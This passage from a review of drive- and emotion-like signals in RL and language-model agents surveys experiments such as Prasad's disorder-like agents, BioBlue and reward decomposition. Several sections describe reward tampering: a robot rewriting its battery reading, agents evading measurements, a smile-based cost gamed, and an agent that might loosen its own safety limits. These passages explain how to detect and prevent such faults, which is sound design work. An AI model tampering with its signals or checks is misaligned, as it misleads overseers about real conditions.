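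| Controller | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting state | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Lasting state, no momentum | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Valence stayed near zero throughout the runs in the first row, so the result doesn't show a failure to recover. The setup in the second row also has hardly any memory, because with Subaharan's settings valence equals the previous reading. The main difference is that in the second row the program fed valence back to the model.

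The table also reports only the controller's numbers, not the quality or consistency of the replies. Subaharan checked separately that different fixed settings changed the model's tone, but did not score the change. The measurements therefore show that too much momentum can stop the mood variable from recovering within 25 turns, but whether users would find the agent more consistent remains untested.

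### A separate emotion agent

*Learning Evolving Latent Strategies for Multi-Agent Language Systems without Model Fine-Tuning* (Tang, 2025) uses five separate language models as advisers, representing emotion, reason, habit, risk and social standing. They suggest moves on a 10 × 10 grid, and a sixth model, the meta-controller, makes the decision.

The emotion adviser's mood runs from 0 to 2. It rises by 0.5 for food and by 0.3 whenever the meta-controller adopts the adviser's suggestion, and falls by 1 for stepping on a trap. The program uses mood to set how many steps the shared body can take each round, so a bad mood slows the group regardless of how the models respond to it. The advisers' learned action values may have no effect, because they enter the prompts only as suggestions.

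Over six rounds, the meta-controller adopted the emotion adviser's suggestions about 40 times, compared with an average of about 38 for each of the other four advisers. Tang concludes that the meta-controller had worked out that mood affects speed and speed affects success. Chance could also explain the difference, because the emotion adviser received about 21 per cent of all adoptions and would be expected to receive 20 per cent if the meta-controller picked advisers at random. The adviser was also rewarded for being persuasive, which may have raised its count. Cutting the link between mood and speed would test Tang's explanation. If it is right, the meta-controller should then adopt the emotion adviser's suggestions less often.

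### Springdrift's readings from activity logs

Springdrift keeps a language-model agent running for weeks with a permanent record of its work. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes how ordinary code, without asking a model, turns that record into five percentages: desperation, calm, confidence, frustration and pressure. Desperation rises with repeated attempts to use a failing tool and with rejections by the agent's safety checks. Calm changes slowly, moving only 15 per cent of the way towards its new target each cycle. Pressure combines the other four:

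pressure = 0.45 × desperation + 0.25 × frustration + 0.15 × (100 − confidence) + 0.15 × (100 − calm)

The agent sees the readings as one line in every prompt. It can narrow the task, ask the operator for help, respond in some other way or do nothing. Brady drew on research into emotion-like representations inside language models (covered in "Working out which signal caused an action"). Springdrift does not measure those representations, so an agent whose work looks clean gets a low reading whatever is happening inside its model.

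In April 2026 a faulty safety check began rejecting every reply, even one-word acknowledgements. Desperation rose from 0 to 80 per cent in two cycles and pressure reached 50, while calm stayed at 83. This pattern suggested a sudden fault rather than a gradual decline. The operator found and fixed the bug, and Brady acknowledges that the readings only made the problem visible.

Brady removed an earlier feature that let the readings adjust the safety thresholds, because an agent under pressure might have loosened its own limits. Letting the readings tighten the thresholds but not loosen them would also be unsafe. With that design, rejections during the April fault would have raised desperation, which would have tightened the check and caused more rejections.

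### The artificial id

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes training a drive as a separate component, the "id", which would decide whether the agent should continue, stop or change what it is doing. A language model, the "ego", would plan the details. Shkolnikov borrows these terms from psychoanalysis only to name the two functions. The id would train across many environments and carry its state from one task to the next. An outside system would control which actions the agent may take. The ego would still interpret the id's priorities, so it could misread them much as a model can misread a prompt.

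Shkolnikov tested only whether a useful drive can develop without reasoning or a stated goal. In a simulated dish, a controller with 20 parameters steers a body. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When it runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the body. Controllers that stay near food last longer and leave more copies, although none receives a reward for finding food.

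In the first world, the controllers evolved a constant backward push that kept the body near the food without using its sensors. Shkolnikov then redesigned the world so that this strategy would not work. In three runs, the evolved controllers spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of the time near food, compared with 40.5 per cent for the best constant push and 67 per cent for Shkolnikov's hand-built controller. After the food sensor was reversed, controllers that could no longer evolve spent under 1 per cent of the time near food. Populations that kept evolving recovered to above 40.5 per cent in all three runs.

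These results support the limited claim about learning a drive. Shkolnikov has not connected the id to a language model, so the results do not show that it would improve an agent that reasons in words.

### Comparing a drive with a reminder

A drive can appear to work because it mentions a need at all, even if its level and timing add nothing. Testing this requires a plain instruction that names the same needs and a random signal of the same size. The experiments made other comparisons:

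| Work | What the drive or signal was compared with |
|---|---|
| D2A | Three other agent designs |
| GEMS | The same system without F |
| Subaharan's controller | No lasting state, and different amounts of momentum |
| Tang's emotion adviser | The other four advisers |
| Springdrift | Nothing |
| Artificial id | No learned controller, constant pushes, and lifetimes unrelated to food |

Making lifetimes unrelated to food comes closest to using a random signal, because controllers still mutate and replace one another, but food no longer affects which ones survive. In the redesigned world, none of the populations with these lifetimes beat the best constant push.

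Testing a plain instruction takes little extra work. *TerraLingua* (2026), for example, varies the motivational text its simulated agents receive. Some get none, some are free to choose their own goals, and others are encouraged to create things.

For the inspection robot, a designer could compare four prompts: one with no mention of needs, one with a fixed reminder to keep the battery charged, one with the real battery message, and one with battery messages copied from a different patrol. The copied messages have realistic wording and numbers, but they don't track the robot's actual charge. In all four versions, a separate program should send the robot back to the dock before its charge runs out. If the copied messages prevent as many of these forced returns as the real ones, the robot is not using its battery level, and a fixed reminder may do just as well.

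## How these agents go wrong

The same faulty behaviour can have several causes. If the inspection robot spends all day on its dock, its energy signal may be outweighing everything else, it may have learned to avoid an aisle where it once got stuck, or its battery gauge may have jammed at 10 per cent. Each cause needs a different repair, so an assessor should test for the cause before changing any weights.

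| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One activity takes up nearly all the agent's time | Its reward never runs out, or its scale is too large | Switch off that reward and see whether other activities return | Add a set point, a cap or a reward that shrinks with repetition |
| One need drifts while the others stay on target | Other signals always outweigh it, or it never reaches the part of the program that decides | Start the agent with only that need off target | Add an override or a floor for that need |
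| The agent avoids something that is now safe | It never goes back, so its old estimate never changes | Make the agent go there and see whether the estimate recovers | Arrange supervised visits or put a temporary cost on the detour |
| The signal improves but the real condition does not | The agent changes or evades the measurement | Compare the signal with an independent gauge | Keep the gauge and the reward calculation out of the agent's reach |
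| The agent repeats a pattern whatever its condition | It copies its own recent actions | Give it the same situation without the history | Remove old actions from the prompt, or let a program set the amounts |
| The agent hardly acts | Acting costs more than it earns | Set the cost of acting to zero | Lower the cost or raise the task reward |

These agents can also linger beside a source of noise, which "Measuring curiosity, boredom and confusion" covers, or travel constantly between activities, which "Preventing constant switching and setting the balance" covers.

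### Seven patterns from seven small changes

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) deliberately caused failures in 1,375 runs. The paper is a single-author preprint. Nearly all of its agents act in small grid worlds, where they can turn left, turn right or move forward. They learn with PPO, which Tiwari also used. Each agent computes six appraisals, including "coping potential", the share of known threats that are outside its view.

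For each pattern, Prasad changed either one reward term or the discount factor, and trained agents at four strengths of that change. The patterns are named after psychiatric disorders, but Prasad calls them computational analogies and has not checked them against human or animal behaviour.

| Prasad's label | What the change does | Measure | Ordinary PPO | Four rising strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
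| Anxiety | Penalises threats in view | Choice of a valuable goal beside lava | 0.73 | 0.43, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalises threats out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.26, 0.70 |
| Compulsive checking | Rewards returns to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.16, 0.26, 0.29 |
| Depression | Charges for each forward move | Share of actions that move forward | 0.81 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.00, 0.00 |
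| Impulsivity | Lowers γ | Choice of a nearer, smaller reward | 0.46 | 0.61, 0.56, 1.00, 0.94 |
| Addiction | Rewards every step on a useless tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.00 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.50, 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Punishes a tile on the short route | Distance from the tile | 2.20 | 2.99, 3.22, 3.88, 5.76 |

The addiction agents are the clearest case of one signal taking over an agent's behavior. The tile starts to dominate at a reward of about 0.05 per step. With γ at 0.99, a long stay on the tile gives a discounted total of up to 5, while the goal gives its reward only once. The inspection robot would have the same problem if it received a little reward for every second on its dock, regardless of its battery level.

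Prasad overstates the results in describing all seven responses as graded and steadily increasing with strength. The impulsivity and addiction figures dip in places, though within the margin of error, and forward movement drops abruptly between two strengths. Prasad also chose some of the strengths after trial runs, partly because they gave a graded response. Prasad reports limiting the analysis of symptoms to runs that solve the task at least half the time, but that rule cannot have applied to every row, because an agent that never moves forward cannot reach a goal.

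### What the controls rule out

Prasad ran four controls without the added terms. Ordinary PPO chose the goal beside the lava at a rate of 0.73, PPO with random numbers in place of the appraisals at 0.60, PPO with a curiosity reward at 1.00, and PPO with the appraisals alone at 0.53. Unlike the most "anxious" agents, none of the controls avoided that goal altogether.

The anxiety agents also had the appraisals, so the fairest comparison is with the control at 0.53. Compared with that control, the weakest penalty made no clear difference (0.43 ± 0.18), but the strongest still had a large effect.

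An assessor who looked only at checking rates could mistake a curious agent that keeps failing for one that earns reward by checking. In one lava grid, the curiosity control reached the goal in only 6 per cent of episodes, and its checking rate was 0.14, close to the 0.16 of agents with a moderate checking reward.

Prasad obtained stronger evidence about the cause of the avoidance by keeping the anxiety penalty at full strength but shuffling the appraisals between situations, replacing them with random numbers, or using a different appraisal. With the real signal, agents never took the risky route and stayed 6.64 squares from the threat on average. With the altered signals, they avoided the route at most 20 per cent of the time and stayed 3.0 to 3.5 squares away. The avoidance therefore depended on when the penalty came, not just on its size. Most of the language-model experiments in the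 previous section lacked such a comparison.

Prasad also tried three of the changes in a 3D world where agents saw only raw images. The depression and addiction patterns appeared again, but the anxiety pattern could not, because the unmodified agent already took the safe route every time. The main text and appendix differ on the number of runs; one lists 60 and the other 36. According to the main text, the addiction agents moved forward about as often as before, but in the appendix the share of forward moves falls from 0.73 to as low as 0.47. It is therefore unclear whether the addiction term affected only the intended behaviour.

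### Repairing the checking reward

The checking mechanism in the table was Prasad's third attempt. The first penalised the agent for being uncertain about its next action, which rewarded decisiveness and so reduced checking. The second gave a fixed bonus for each return to a checkpoint. A small bonus had no effect, and a larger one trapped agents in an endless loop. No bonus size produced a moderate amount of checking.

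Suppose the time and charge used by each repeat measurement lower a warehouse robot's score by 0.08. The robot never repeats a measurement if the fixed bonus for doing so is 0.07, but keeps measuring indefinitely if the bonus is 0.10.

Prasad fixed this by halving the bonus at every return. If the robot gets 0.4 for the first repeat, then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, it measures three times and moves on. Doubling the first bonus to 0.8 adds only one more repeat. The total can never exceed twice the first bonus, so the designer can easily compare it with the task reward. The designer also has to decide when the bonus resets. Prasad reset it at the start of every episode, but a robot on continuous patrol might reset it when a rack gives a new kind of reading.

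### Avoidance that outlasts its cause

Removing a faulty reward does not always remove the behaviour it produced. Prasad took the agents from the strongest setting and trained them further, with the change either kept or removed. Each figure averages five runs:

| Pattern | Measure | Change kept | Change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Checking | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 |
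| Addiction | Time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Depression | Forward moves | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | Choice of the risky goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Impulsivity | Choice of the far reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The first three patterns disappeared, while the other four mostly persisted. An agent corrects its estimate of an action's value by taking that action. An avoidant agent keeps taking the safe route, which still earns something, so it never learns that the other route is no longer harmful. If the inspection robot once got trapped behind a pallet in an aisle and now values entering that aisle at −4, the estimate can stay at −4 for months after someone has moved the pallet.

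The average of 0.20 for the anxiety and post-traumatic stress agents obscures the results of individual runs. Five runs would give that average, with its margin of 0.39, if one agent recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all.

Prasad first tried to treat these agents by rewarding them for reaching the feared route, but this failed because they never went there. Prasad then penalised the safe route and reduced the penalty to zero during training, an approach modelled on exposure therapy. When the agents returned to the original environment, the anxiety group chose the feared route 93% of the time over 15 runs, and the post-traumatic stress group 90% of the time over 10. This is good evidence that breaking the avoidance can work when the feared route is survivable.

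The treated anxiety agents chose the risky goal more often than agents that never had the penalty. In Prasad's grid that may be an improvement, because the safe goal is worth only 0.15 times as much as the risky one. A warehouse robot might be too willing to enter dangerous aisles after similar treatment. An operator should first confirm that the aisle is clear, and an assessor should compare the repaired robot with both the original and the faulty one.

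### When two changes interact

One fault can hide another. In Prasad's combined runs, the mania term alone gave death rates of 0.70 and 0.82 at its two highest strengths, but the death rate fell to 0.00 when Prasad also lowered γ. In the preprint, Prasad explains that dying in lava takes several committed steps, which a short-sighted agent will not take, and suggests that impulsivity might likewise make manic risk-taking less deadly in people.

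That conclusion extrapolates far from a grid world, and the agents' behaviour has other possible explanations. Running into lava ends the episode and its penalties, so some of the "manic" agents may have been trying to end the penalties rather than seeking danger. The results for the combination also include only the death rate, and an agent that stood still would score 0.00 too. When Prasad combined anxiety with severe depression, the agent did stop moving, so its choice of route no longer revealed anything about avoidance.

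Prasad also maps the seven patterns in two dimensions, pursuit of reward and avoidance of threat, and describes mania as the mirror image of anxiety. But the published coordinates, (0, 1) for anxiety and (1, −0.2) for mania, are nearly at right angles. The separate measures are more useful for diagnosis than the map.

### Language models that lose a target

A set point is meant to prevent runaway maximisation, but a language model can overshoot the target even when it has information about it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on four simple tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model received the current quantities and rewards as text and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

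| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both often pushed one far above its target, and sometimes neglected one |
| Harvest two resources with diminishing returns | Both tended to harvest only one |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

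The failures usually followed a period of good control. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume one of them and ended with it 227 above the target. In another run, it increased its consumption by about 5 units at a time until one quantity was almost 11,000 above the target. The correct response to an excess was to consume nothing and wait, and both models did this when they had only one quantity to control.

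In one harvesting run, Claude 3.5 Haiku first divided its 10 units per step between the two resources. From step 11 it put nearly everything into one, and it finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the reward for each unit were 1 divided by that resource's total so far, a unit of the neglected resource would by then have been worth seven times as much as a unit of the other. A hint in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved the results, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with the hint at totals of 125 and 1,105.

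Averaging across runs can hide a model's failure to balance two resources. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, points out that a model may favour one resource in some runs and the other in the rest, which makes the average look balanced. It also reports that models rarely recover once they have switched to a single objective. Assessors should therefore look at the longest and the largest departures from target in each run.

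The experiments do not establish how often these failures happen or what causes them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their logs but give no overall failure rates. They suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, fall back on maximising, treat a surplus of one thing as making up for a lack of another, or drift during long repetitive conversations. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract favours copying, but does not settle why the runaway failures appear only with several objectives. The models did not strictly need the history to choose well, so clearing it before each step would test the copying explanation. The prompt told them to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged maximising.

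Both models date from 2024 and have been replaced by much more capable ones, so the results do not show how current models would do. They are still a reason to test any new model over many steps and with at least two needs. For managing battery charge and motor temperature, a short program that compares each reading with its set point is more reliable than a language model that chooses the amounts.

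### Changing the signal instead of its cause

An agent can sometimes reduce a deficit by altering the measurement. Suppose the inspection robot is at 50 per cent charge, with a set point of 80. Under the drive-reduction formula from the earlier worked example, charging to 80 earns a reward of 9. If the robot can write to the file that stores its battery reading, entering "80" earns the same reward in one step. Because later rewards are discounted, the faster method is worth more. A learner that does this once by accident is likely to repeat it until the battery runs flat.

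The robot's confusion signal can fail in a similar but subtler way. If the robot can set its own uncertainty estimates, it can raise them to make any odd reading seem less puzzling, without changing anything about the rack.

Some agents could evade a measurement without tampering with anything. In Prasad's grids, an agent can raise its coping potential by turning until the lava is out of view, although the lava is just as close. Prasad also recorded the agents' distance from the lava, which was a useful check because it did not enter the reward. The distances show that the anxiety agents did more than look away, at least in the grid with the risky goal.

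An assessor can apply the same idea to the battery by fitting a second gauge that the robot cannot write to and that does not affect its reward. If the two gauges diverge only after certain actions, those actions are probably interfering with the first gauge. A designer can prevent direct tampering by running the gauge and the reward calculation in a separate process. The robot can still keep its confusion low by avoiding difficult racks, so someone also has to check which racks it has inspected.

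### Fixed intrinsic costs

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design for general machine intelligence built around built-in drives. An *intrinsic cost* module measures the agent's immediate discomfort, such as low energy or damage. Designers write this module by hand, and learning cannot change it, which is meant to stop the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. A second module, the *trainable critic*, learns to predict future intrinsic costs, and the agent plans actions that keep the total low. LeCun suggests costs that would encourage curiosity, empathy and contact with people, as well as costs that protect the machine.

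In the warehouse, the designer might fix a penalty of 1 for each unit of battery deficit and 50 for bumping into a person. The critic could then learn that collisions are common in narrow aisles during shift changes, and the robot would avoid those aisles then. The penalty for a collision would stay at 50 no matter how much the critic learned.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that this leaves a technical alignment problem unsolved, meaning that nobody knows how to make such a system want what its designers intend. Fixing a formula also preserves any mistakes the designer made in it. A cost for low charge is easy to write, but nobody has shown how to write one that would make a highly capable agent care about people. A cost for human unhappiness, for example, would have to rely on something the machine can detect, such as facial expressions. The agent could then lower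 the cost by getting people to smile, whether or not they were happy. The critic adds another uncertainty because it learns and may generalise in ways the designer did not foresee.

LeCun's answer to worries about AI safety in general, rather than to Byrnes, is that engineers will refine such objectives gradually, as they did jet engines. That is reasonable for faults that show up in testing and do limited damage. It is less convincing for signal manipulation, because an agent that has learned to produce the right sensor readings without doing its task can look successful.

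Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that designers can permanently fix good behaviour when they build an agent. An agent that keeps learning could dilute its original settings or deliberately discard them. LeCun's fixed module partly addresses this problem because learning cannot change the costs themselves, but it can still change the critic and the plans based on it. Minai concludes that people should expect no more of a generally intelligent machine than of a well-behaved person or a trained animal. LeCun's approach is practical for the inspection robot, whose costs are few and measurable, but Byrnes's objection becomes serious when designers rely on the same approach to instil concern for people.

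### Whether a capable machine needs curiosity

LeCun's list of costs includes one for curiosity, and researchers disagree about whether a capable agent needs such a drive. Minai argues that an agent without curiosity, self-preservation and motivation to learn could not succeed in a complex, changing world. Minai bases this argument on animals, the only generally intelligent agents known so far.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that any capable agent must investigate the unfamiliar. It denies that the agent needs anything like the human emotion of curiosity, which includes enjoying discovery and valuing knowledge for its own sake. The agent could instead estimate the *value of information*, or how much an observation is likely to help with its other goals.

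Suppose the inspection robot estimates a 10 per cent chance of finding an overheating rack in an unvisited aisle. It gains 20 points for finding one and loses 3 for making the trip. The information is worth 2 points on average, so the robot stays away. If a heat alarm raises the chance to 30 per cent, the information is worth 6 points and the robot goes. A robot with a novelty reward of 4 points would go in both cases.

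Some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have estimated, but the essay argues that an agent could still allow for them by noticing how often such discoveries have proved useful and setting aside time for small investigations. It argues similarly about boredom, saying that an agent could try many options until further search offered almost no gain, then repeat the best one forever without finding this tedious. The essay also suggests that an agent that did care about feeling good might make itself feel good all the time, which would be signal manipulation.

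The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Minai mainly describes a job that an agent must do and the essay describes different ways to do it. The essay's example of success without emotion is the chess program Stockfish, which is weak evidence against Minai because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. The essay is also about superintelligence, which it assumes can estimate the value of information well. Current learning agents often cannot, which is why a separate curiosity signal helped in Peterson and Verstynen's task with a misleading best option.

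A built-in curiosity reward is therefore useful for an agent that cannot yet judge which information will help, but there is no reason to expect the rest of human curiosity to come with it. According to the essay, an agent rewarded early for exploring might develop exploratory drives of its own, but these would probably differ from ours. The inspection robot could search every new aisle and still take no interest in why a rack had overheated, unless its signals or its task rewarded finding out.

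## Working out which signal caused an action

When the inspection robot repeats a measurement, its log may show the entry "confusion high". A programmer chose the word "confusion", and the robot would behave the same way under any other label, so the word itself doesn't explain the action. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". Researchers who use such names assume what they still have to show. The essay *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints his remedy, which was to call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) found that researchers still used such names decades later, including for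 benchmarks, which they name after the skills they hope to test.

McDermott's remedy works for the robot too. "It measured again because signal 3 was high" explains very little until an engineer adds how the program computes signal 3 and what the robot would have done if signal 3 had been zero. The program might, for example, divide the gap between two estimates by their combined uncertainty.

### Three kinds of evidence

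An assessor can look for a signal's effect in three ways:

| Evidence | What the assessor does | Result for the robot | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded values | Reads every signal at the moment of choice | Confusion was high | A signal can be high without affecting the choice |
| A choice split by signal | Compares each module's values for two actions | Confusion favoured repeating the measurement by 6 points | Modulators, which change how the robot decides but give no action a score |
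| A changed signal | Reruns the decision with one signal altered | Without confusion, the robot recharges | A second signal that would have produced the same action alone |

Recorded values are easy to collect, but they show only that a signal and an action occurred together. An odd reading from an unfamiliar rack may raise curiosity and confusion at once, and the log alone isn't enough to separate their effects.

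Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an agent's input that most affect its output, can lead to a similar mistake. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used these maps and found their explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They then tested such explanations by intervening in Atari games and checking whether the agent's behaviour changed as the explanations implied. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it.

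### Splitting a choice by signal

*Reward decomposition* means keeping a separate action value for each signal, so that an engineer can split a choice into its causes. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, explain a choice by subtracting each module's value for the rejected action from its value for the chosen one. With the invented values from "Rules for choosing one action", the differences between repeating the measurement and recharging are:

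energy −5, curiosity +4, confusion +6, boredom 0, total +5

With only four signals, an operator can read the whole list. For agents with many more, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The program adds up the disadvantages, which come to 5 here, then adds up advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total. Confusion's advantage of 6 is enough by itself, so the short explanation is that confusion outweighed the need to recharge.

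A signal's advantage can be sufficient for an action without being necessary. Here confusion is both. Without it, the total would be 4 − 5 = −1 and the robot would recharge. Without curiosity, the total would still be 6 − 5 = +1 and the robot would measure again. If curiosity had also favoured measuring again by 6, removing either signal would leave +1 and the action would not change. An assessor who removed only one signal at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither mattered, so it is worth removing signals in pairs as well.

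The explanation also depends on which rejected action the operator asks about. Compared with entering the new aisle, repeating the measurement scores +5 for energy, −4 for curiosity, +5 for confusion and −1 for boredom. Energy counted against the measurement when the alternative was the dock, but it counts for the measurement when the alternative is a long trip into the aisle. Neither energy nor confusion alone outweighs the combined −5 from curiosity and boredom, so this explanation has to include both advantages.

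These sums explain the choice only if the robot adds its modules' values. If it followed the highest single value, it would enter the aisle because curiosity scored that action at 8, and the totals would be irrelevant. The list also doesn't include modulators. In an earlier example, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the robot's choice between scanning and recharging, but no module would have shown a score for the discount factor. To find such an effect, the assessor has to change the modulator and let the action values adjust.

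### Values that describe the wrong behaviour

A decomposition can add up correctly and still mislead, because each module's value depends on a prediction of what the robot will do next. When modules learn separately by Q-learning, each one's values are calculated as if it would control every later action. In the earlier example, a corridor leads to both a charger and a new aisle, and the robot always chooses the charger at the end. The correct differences in value between the corridor and the nearby bay are therefore +3 for energy and −6 for curiosity. Separately trained modules give +3 and +1.2, from which an operator would wrongly conclude that the corridor serves both signals.

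Juozapaitis and colleagues found this fault in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, where they could calculate the true values. An agent with separately trained modules reached the square below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. The decomposition showed that the agent avoided the treasure because taking it would end the run, while the gold module predicted that the agent could still collect gold after any other action. The robot in "One combined reward or a separate learner for each signal" kept waiting for the same reason.

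Sarsa modules learn from the action the whole agent takes, which avoids that error but introduces a smaller one. During training the agent makes some random moves to explore, and Sarsa's value estimates include the resulting losses. Suppose the inspection robot moves at random 10 per cent of the time, and one of its four possible moves beside a loading ramp would lose it 40 points. Its values then include an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.25 × 40 = 1 point for every step beside the ramp. After training the robot stops making random moves, but an explanation based on those values would still include the loss.

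Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend updating every module towards the action with the highest combined value. They prove that each module's values then converge to the correct ones for the best policy if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, although the network version came close to the true values in the grid world. This method is a better default than Sarsa for a robot that has to explain its choices.

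Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied the decomposition to a simulated lunar lander. Its designers had added *shaping rewards*, small rewards that speed up learning, for flying slowly and approaching the pad. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, these rewards accounted for almost all of the agent's preference for one action over another. In the separately trained agent, some modules that could only ever receive penalties predicted large positive rewards. The researchers traced this to the training software, which had produced small positive errors early on and then amplified them. Neither problem would have been visible in a single total. They say that, as far as they know, only their approach could reveal the dominance of the shaping rewards, but an engineer could also retrain the lander without those rewards and compare.

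The method also works for agents that don't choose actions by their estimated values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds it to actor-critic learners, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. PPO, the algorithm used to train Tiwari's and Prasad's agents, usually has this structure.

### What people understood from the explanations

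Engineers wrote those case studies, and an operator may learn less from the same numbers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations on 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four objects to attack, 14 times. One group saw only the game, while the other groups also saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, saliency maps, or both. The participants predicted each choice before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent worked.

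People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 such studies). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

The explanations were less useful for predicting the next action. Accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not improve over the session. At three of the decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Some of them said they tried to consider everything on the screen.

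Reward bars did help a few people find a real fault. The agent expected heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy, which the researchers called "paranoia". Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The fault came from the Sarsa problem described above. The agent had sometimes attacked allies at random during training, and its values still included the penalties for doing so.

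These results suggest that the inspection robot should give a short explanation by default and show the full set of values on request. Anderson and colleagues also suggest explanations on demand, but they tested full sets of bars, so it is unknown whether minimal explanations would have avoided the overload.

Points are also an awkward unit for an operator, who may not know whether a difference of 5 is large. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to replace rewards with the probabilities of events that people can recognise. Their planner calculates the chance of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint:

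chance of success = chance of finishing now safely + chance of safely continuing × chance of success from the next state

Suppose the inspection robot has a 5 per cent chance of running out of charge on each move and the dock is two moves away. Its chance of arriving is 0.95², or about 90 per cent. If it first repeats the measurement, which uses as much charge as a move, its chance falls to 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. The operator can judge that difference without knowing how the designer scaled the energy reward.

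The lander maximised reward and its decomposition still exposed a design fault, so Ringstrom and Schrater overstate their case when they argue that maximising reward destroys interpretability. Their planner needs a model that gives reliable probabilities, and somebody still has to decide whether a second measurement is worth 4 percentage points of risk. A designer could keep the rewards and display these probabilities next to them.

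### An affect signal for human teachers

Some researchers present an agent's internal calculations as something like an emotion, because people interpret emotional cues easily. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, propose a signal for people teaching a robot. They examined an existing collection of 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents, and found that observers often thought a failing or exploring agent was learning nothing. A teacher who believes this may interrupt the agent just as its estimates are improving.

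Hilpert and colleagues' signal, "Insight", averages the absolute values of the last few temporal-difference errors. If the last five errors were 0.1, −0.2, 1.0, 0 and −0.2, Insight would be 1.5 / 5 = 0.3. They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot that gained reward for removing dirt and reaching the exit and lost reward for breaking vases. Insight peaked early in training, before the robot's rewards visibly improved, and then mostly faded as its behaviour settled. The peak within each run also moved backwards from the exit towards the start, as the robot learned which earlier steps led to the reward.

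The signal stayed strongest at the vases, which the researchers compare to trauma, though not literally. This can be described more simply: the robot had not finished learning about vases because it avoided them. At the learning rate of 0.1 they used, and ignoring later rewards, the first collision produces an error of 1, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, so the error stays large if the robot rarely hits a vase. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a spike in the signal could explain why a robot avoids a clear corner. But the spike occurs only when the robot goes there, so the operator would need a record of earlier visits.

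Like Tiwari's stress signal, Insight would stay high if rewards were random, even when the robot had nothing left to learn. The cleaning task did not test this case because it gave fixed rewards for each event. The team also did not test the signal on human teachers, so its effect on their teaching is unknown. Insight combines errors of every kind into one number, so it can show that the robot is revising its estimates but not whether hunger for charge or curiosity caused its last move.

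### Inferring weights from behaviour

An assessor who cannot read an agent's values may still learn something about them from its behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for the rewards that would make the observed actions likely. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to 25 people walking through a virtual room. They were told to follow a path, avoid obstacles, collect targets, or combine these tasks.

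The researchers modelled each walker as a set of modules, one for each kind of object:

module value = reward × γ^distance

The researchers added the values for every object in the room and assumed that people usually, but not always, take the direction with the highest total. A computer then searched for the rewards and discount factors that made the observed steps most probable. For each person and task, they fitted the model to three walks and used it to predict a fourth, in a new layout.

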